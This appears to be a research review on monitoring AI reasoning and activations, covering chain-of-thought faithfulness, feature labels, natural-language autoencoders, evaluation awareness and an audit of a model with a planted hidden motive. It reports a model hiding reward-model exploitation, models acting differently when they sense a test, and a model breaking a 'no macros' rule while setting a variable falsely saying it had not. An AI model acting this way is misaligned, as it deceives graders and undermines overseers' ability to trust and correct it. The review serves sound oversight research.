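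### Enough information to monitor

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, responded to the hint experiments by Anthropic and others in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain at face value. It asks the more practical question of whether chains contain enough information for developers to monitor models, even if they don't contain everything relevant to every decision.

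METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that it was using one.

The hint experiments don't contradict this result, because a model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without working anything out. METR's monitor could also succeed when the chain is partly false, because an invented justification, though unfaithful as an explanation, can contain traces of the clue that reveal the model used it.

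The result covers only reasoning that a model has to write down, and what it has to write down can change as models improve. The filler experiments suggest that by 2026 some models could do useful work without writing it out, at least on synthetic tasks.

### Which steps matter?

Reading a true and clear chain may still not tell us which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut chains off after each step and let the model finish them 50 times from there, counting how often it reached its original answer. They define the importance of a step as its advantage:

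A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text s before the step, and Q(s, a) is the chance after the model writes step a. In one geometry problem, a step about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. An earlier step about a possible error in the problem setup had almost the same wording but no effect.

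The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 0.1. In the main test, on math problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved with extended thinking turned off, only 1.8% of steps qualified. Language models then had to pick out those steps from the text alone. The score measured how well they ranked consequential steps above the rest. A perfect ranking would score 1 and guessing about 0.02, but random error in the measurements limits the score that even an ideal judge could achieve.

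| Responses | Judges trained for the task | Approximate limit set by measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Ending in a wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | 0.6 |
| Ending in a correct answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

Judges without this training did much worse, and the best scored about a ninth of the limit. Even the better result for wrong answers may be partly an artifact, because the consequential step in those responses is often the one where the model states its final answer, which is easy to spot.

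Du and colleagues conclude that readable reasoning is not the same as interpretable reasoning. But this failure differs from the one in the trigonometry case. Neither self-checking step includes any indication of how much it matters, so a reader who guesses wrong has inferred something that isn't in the text. The chain mostly leaves out how important each step is, which makes it incomplete rather than false.

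A step with no advantage can also be necessary. If a model always evaluates a logical expression correctly, resampling from any point leads to the right answer, so no step changes the odds of success, even though the model may need to write those steps to reach the answer.

The same measure shows a problem with checking whether a chain mentions a hint. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, this time in thinking mode, 100 anecdotes and asked whether each narrator was in the wrong. Without a suggested verdict, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step. When a verdict was suggested, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time, up from 37%. In most cases, the suggestion seems to have settled the answer before the reasoning began. A chain that mentioned the suggestion would pass the usual test even if no step in it affected the answer. All the models that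 produced these chains had eight billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Labels for features

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into directions called features, and a person or a language model gives each feature a short label such as "dogs". Like an NLA's explanation, a label is not an input to the model being explained, so renaming a feature doesn't change that model's computation. But an NLA explains one activation at a time, while a label has to fit every input that activates the feature.

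Suppose a feature responds to passages about dogs, and its label is "rain". People can describe the feature's pattern, but the label is wrong. Another feature might respond to passages with nothing in common that anyone could state. Any specific label for it will be wrong too, but writing a better one won't help. This second feature is the counterpart of the garbled string, but here the feature itself is illegible, and the label "rain" would be readable on either feature.

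Researchers commonly score a label by how well it predicts activations. A language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to various passages. The score is the correlation between the predictions â and the actual activations a:

score = cov(â, a) / (σ_â σ_a)

The covariance in the numerator measures how much the two rise and fall together, and dividing by their standard deviations puts the score on a scale from −1 to 1.

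An example with 16 passages shows how this merges the two problems. Four passages each are about a dog, a cat, a horse and a sheep, and one passage about each animal mentions rain. The dog feature has an activation of 1 on the four dog passages and 0 on the others. With the label "dogs", the predictor gets every activation right, so the score is 1. With the label "rain", it predicts activity on the four passages that mention rain, only one of which is about a dog. That is the overlap expected by chance, so the score is 0.

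Now suppose the patternless feature responds to four passages, one about each animal, and one of the four mentions rain. The label "rain" again scores 0, and so does each animal's name. Someone who sees only a score of 0 can't tell whether to look for a better label or give up on the feature.

We could separate the cases if we knew the best score that any label could get. That score is 1 for the dog feature, so its low score is due entirely to the label. But nobody can try every label, and a label that listed the patternless feature's four passages would also score 1 on this set. Testing on new passages rules out such lists, but doesn't reveal the best possible label. The score also doesn't measure honesty, since "No pattern found" correctly describes the patternless feature but predicts nothing.

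An incomplete label also lowers the score. If a feature responds to all the dog and sheep passages but its label is "dogs", the score is about 0.58. The label correctly describes half the passages that activate the feature but doesn't cover the rest, much like Madsen and colleagues' "sports" label.

Evaluation without labels tests the feature directly, so a bad label can't lower the result. In an intruder test, a judge sees several passages that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. With four passages about dogs and one about horses, the choice is easy. For the patternless feature, the judge sees one passage about each animal and a fifth that doesn't activate the feature, and can only guess, with a 20% chance of being right.

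Running both tests gives a rough diagnosis.

| Intruder test | Label score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Well above chance | High | The feature has a pattern and the label fits it |
| Well above chance | Low | The feature has a pattern, but the label is wrong or incomplete |
| Near chance | Low | The judge can see no pattern, so a new label may not help |
| Near chance | High | The label describes a pattern that the judge missed |

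The diagnosis depends on the judge and on the choice of passages. A feature that responds to the second mention of a name has a clear rule, but a judge comparing topics could easily miss it. The passages that activate a feature most strongly may look alike even if the ones that activate it weakly don't, so testing only the strongest can make the feature seem more consistent than it is. A judge may also see that some passages belong together without having a word for what they share, so the feature passes the test but still has no good short label.

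Both tests measure only which inputs activate a feature. A feature could respond to every passage about a dog without influencing what the model writes next, so a label that means more than "active on passages about dogs" needs an intervention to support it.

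## How does the choice of definition change what a method is said to achieve?

A label can predict which passages activate a feature but still be wrong about what the feature does, so whether it is a good label depends on what researchers want from it. The same goes for an NLA. People judge its explanations by at least five standards:

- A reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text.
- The information in the text survives a paraphrase.
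- The claims are true of the passage.
- The claims are true of the activation.
- The text helps an investigator reach a correct conclusion.

A text can meet one of these standards and fail others. The garbled string about the dog allows a near-perfect reconstruction but is no use to an investigator. A copy of the passage contains only true claims about the passage, but an investigator may learn nothing new from it.

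### Reconstruction, paraphrase and the passage

NLAs do well by the reconstruction standard. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means that a reconstructor trained with the verbalizer recovers most of the variance from the text alone. But Denamganaï points out that the score ignores the length of an activation, because training scales every activation to the same length. Šekrst and Geld add that each NLA reads only one layer, so a high score doesn't show what the model represents in other layers.

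Most of the information also survives paraphrasing. On the released Qwen NLA, Denamganaï found that paraphrasing an explanation damaged the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as replacing it with an explanation from another conversation. Some words might still have unusual meanings for the reconstructor, and the steering experiments tested this for only a few words.

NLAs do much worse when people check the NLAs' claims against the passage. The claims are right about themes more often than about names and details. An NLA trained from false explanations reconstructed well even though almost all its claims were false.

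But better results on the passage wouldn't show that an NLA is worth using. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their prediction tasks. They use the tasks to compare NLAs with each other, not to show that NLAs reveal something the passage doesn't.

### What reading activations could add

Denamganaï works out which claims a monitor (a person or program overseeing a model) could settle from what it reads:

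A_X(x) = ⋂ {A(π′) : X(π′) = x}

Here π′ is a possible run of a model, including its weights, input and computation. X(π′) is what the monitor reads from that run, and A(π′) is the set of true accounts of that run. The formula keeps only the accounts that are true of every run that would look the same to the monitor.

Suppose two models read the passage about a borzoi, and one of them represents the dog as a cat. The transcripts are identical, so a monitor that reads only the transcript can tell that the passage mentions a borzoi, but not which animal each model represents. A monitor that can also read the activations might be able to tell both. Access to activations can therefore give a monitor an advantage only on claims that can't be checked from the transcript alone.

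Most tests of NLA claims, including Denamganaï's, use claims that can be confirmed or refuted from the transcript. These tests can show that an NLA gets easy cases wrong, but not that it gives an auditor an advantage.

There is much less evidence about whether claims are true of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported the NLA explanations, but the explanations were often more specific than the features, so the comparison is imprecise. Dingeto could measure truth exactly, but only in artificial settings. In one, an invented marketplace, probes recovered some details from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, while the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. No one has a comparable figure for a production model such as Opus 4.6.

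A method's name does not always show which standard the method meets. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* presents AVPO, which reconstructs the source text from an activation. A separate question-answering model then evaluates the result. Training rewards the method for recovering the source's meaning and wording. AVPO recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest rival.

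That is an improvement by the passage standard, and people can inspect the reconstructed text. But the method is faithful to the source text rather than to the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg would not call it faithful. If the model mistook the borzoi for a cat, training would still reward AVPO for writing "borzoi", and an auditor would miss the mistake.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

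The measurements of evaluation awareness cover more than we can determine from the transcript. A model is evaluation-aware if it recognizes that it is being tested. Developers worry about this because such a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses, leaving out tool calls, and generated an explanation at each one. A language model then graded whether each explanation indicated awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation received a positive grade.

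Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader's scores matched theirs 97% of the time. This shows that the grader scores explanations much as the researchers do, but it doesn't show that the explanations are right about Opus 4.6.

The grading also depends on what counts as awareness of being tested. An explanation counted as showing awareness if it mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions), but not if it mentioned an Indian chemistry exam. A model could recognize a benchmark's style without suspecting that it is being tested, just as a student might recognize an old exam question in their homework.

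The table combines rates from Anthropic's announcement with the paper's figure for Claude Code, a coding tool.

| Transcripts | Share marked as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal Claude Code sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

Both of the marked Claude Code sessions were about designing evaluations. The researchers treat that 4% as roughly the noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Voiced suspicion was above 5% only in the blackmail test.

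These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens, even when the model stays the same. Suppose each explanation independently has a 0.6% chance of being marked. With 50 tokens, about 26% of transcripts would have at least one marked explanation. The share would be 14% with 25 tokens and 45% with 100.

Grading errors add up in the same way. If the grader wrongly marked 3% of explanations, 78% of ordinary conversations would have at least one false positive. The rate on Claude.ai was under 1%, so the grader must make far fewer such errors there.

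Anthropic says the SWE-bench result indicates that, on 26% of problems, Claude is aware of being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more careful, warning that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. They recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### Three ways of changing the suspicion

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers varied conditions that should affect that belief. They first compared evaluations with ordinary use, which gave the rates above.

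They also steered the model by subtracting its activations on a control prompt from those on a matching prompt stating that it was being tested, then adding the difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, steering toward testing raised the rate and steering away lowered it, even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test.

The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers also added the vector at the layer the NLA reads. The verbalizer may simply have described what they added. That would show that it can recognize a representation of testing, but not that its reports on unsteered activations are correct.

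Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, it turned a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

All three results remain open to the objection from Šekrst and Geld that the model may only be representing how artificial a prompt looks.

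Researchers could also ask the model whether a transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because a model that answers a question can draw new inferences from the whole transcript, and a deceptive model might lie. They think the verbalizer may be honest even when the target model isn't, since training rewards it for encoding the activation fully. Šekrst and Geld reply that an encoding can identify a state completely without describing what the state does.

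### Auditing a model with a planted motive

An audit of a reward-exploiting version of Claude Haiku 3.5 tested whether NLAs help an investigator. An invented Oxford study lists 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this.

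The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original experiment with the target model. It could query the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or search the training data.

To win, the auditor had to show in its report that the target had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. The auditor could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding training data that described the biases, or finding internal evidence that the model connected its own behavior with them. Reporting only that the model put chocolate in every recipe was not enough.

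| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of an NLA | Effect of an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining documents only | No improvement | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining documents and later training data | More wins | No reliable improvement |

Plain search worked well when the auditor had only the pretraining documents, including the invented ones. The auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. It did worse with all the training data because it seemed to assume that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. The NLA's benefit therefore depends partly on how badly the auditor searches.

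The SAEs found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model bias. In a typical success with the NLA, the auditor got the model to show one of its quirks and then found explanations that linked the quirk to known reward-model biases. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the auditor found.

The comparison with SAEs wasn't entirely equal. The researchers trained both tools on generic data, but only the NLA started from the target model's weights, which may have supplied part of the answer.

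The rules for winning raise a similar problem. The researchers changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, and tuned it until it matched their own judgments of 22 reports. The change seems fair, because the old rubric favored auditors who searched training data. But it lets an NLA explanation serve as the evidence for a win, which is safe here only because the researchers planted the motive and know the right answer.

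The table shows what the evidence supports under each of the five standards.

| Standard | Evidence | What researchers can claim | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 | A trained partner can recover most of the variance | Activation length and other layers |
| Paraphrase | Small drops in FVE | Little depends on exact wording | Whether most words keep their ordinary meanings |
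| True of the passage | Themes right more often than details | The text often gives the right topic | Little, since anyone can check the passage |
| True of the activation | General agreement with SAEs, and a few interventions | Some individual claims hold up | The share of claims that are true in a production model |
| Helps an investigator | More wins in an audit with a known answer | NLAs can point to a hidden motive | How often they help or mislead when nobody knows the answer |

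### A source of hypotheses or a record of thought

An auditor who succeeds in only 15% of audits may still be good enough if someone can check the results. If an investigator runs ten independent audits, each with a 13% chance of proposing the right motive, at least one will be right about 75% of the time. If the investigator can test each proposal, the wrong ones waste only time and money. If they can't, and they trust one report at random, they will be right only 13% of the time.

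In one example, early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages. The explanations mentioned the other language so early and persistently that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected mistranslated training data before they found any.

The faulty data existed whether or not the explanations were accurate. If an explanation had also included a made-up home town for the user, the researchers would have searched for the same thing. If it had been wrong about the language, they would probably have found nothing and lost some time. They also doubt that they would have thought to ask a question-answering tool whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

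A harder case involves Claude Mythos Preview, a later model that was told not to use macros in a training task. It used one anyway, and its script included a variable indicating that it hadn't. NLA explanations described the model as thinking about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead the grader. Anthropic's announcement says that NLAs "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection.

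Anyone can confirm that the variable is false by reading the script, but the intention to mislead appears only in the explanations. The model might have set the variable because the instructions mentioned macros, then failed to account for it when writing the rest of the script. If the verbalizer invented the intention, nothing in the transcript would reveal the mistake. A false detail does little harm when it only suggests where to look, but here the unverified intention is the finding.

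Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other means. Šekrst and Geld accept this advice for ordinary behavior, where researchers can inspect training data or intervene on the model. They argue that it fails where people need NLAs most. Nobody knows the right answer when a production model may have a hidden objective, so an investigator may find themes but have no way to confirm them.

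The researchers who trained an NLA from false explanations also say that their results, if they hold for larger models, cast doubt on whether NLAs are useful. But their experiment measured reconstruction and whether the explanations were true of the passage, not whether they helped anyone reach a better conclusion. The audit did measure that, and the NLA helped. Šekrst and Geld's objection is more serious because it applies even to an NLA that does well in audits with known answers.

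### Two sentences that are equally easy to read

Suppose an NLA gives these two explanations of activations from a coding task:

- "This looks like a problem from SWE-bench."
- "The model knows it is being tested and is hiding what it would normally do."

If "NLAs make activations legible" means that people can read the output without special training, it is true of both sentences. But many readers will take it to mean that they now know what the activation contains. They can easily check where the problem came from, which gives the first sentence some support. The second makes claims about a belief and a strategy, which would need an intervention to test. Since both come from the same tool and sound equally confident, a reader who has confirmed the first may trust the second too much.

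### What a paper should state

Papers on these methods could avoid much of this confusion by stating four things.

A trained reconstructor, a language model and a person can get different information from the same text. A paper should name the reader it tested and explain what that reader knew beforehand.

An explanation described as "accurate" could be accurate about the passage, the activation or the computation. Šekrst and Geld propose putting claims that identify a state and claims about what it does in separate fields, which would let readers see in the explanation itself what each claim is about.

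The unit being judged differs between results. The 97% agreement is per explanation, the 26% is per transcript, and the 12% to 15% is per audit. Even a score for ranking claims can depend on the unit. Denamganaï compares true and false accounts within each conversation, which is like letting a monitor set a new threshold for each one. A deployed monitor would have one threshold for all conversations and might do worse.

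Šekrst and Geld define an independent check as one that the verbalizer's training could never have adapted to. A paper should state what result would have shown that the explanation was wrong. Denamganaï suggests testing explanations against false alternatives that are just as specific, because an NLA can match explanations to activations perfectly and still do little better than chance on that test.

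A paper could then replace the claim that NLAs make Claude's suspicions legible with this: "On 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, a language model judged that at least one of 50 explanations indicated awareness of a test. This judge agreed with human readers on 97% of a sample of explanations. Results on other evaluations suggest that Claude's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, but we have not confirmed that Claude believed it was being tested."
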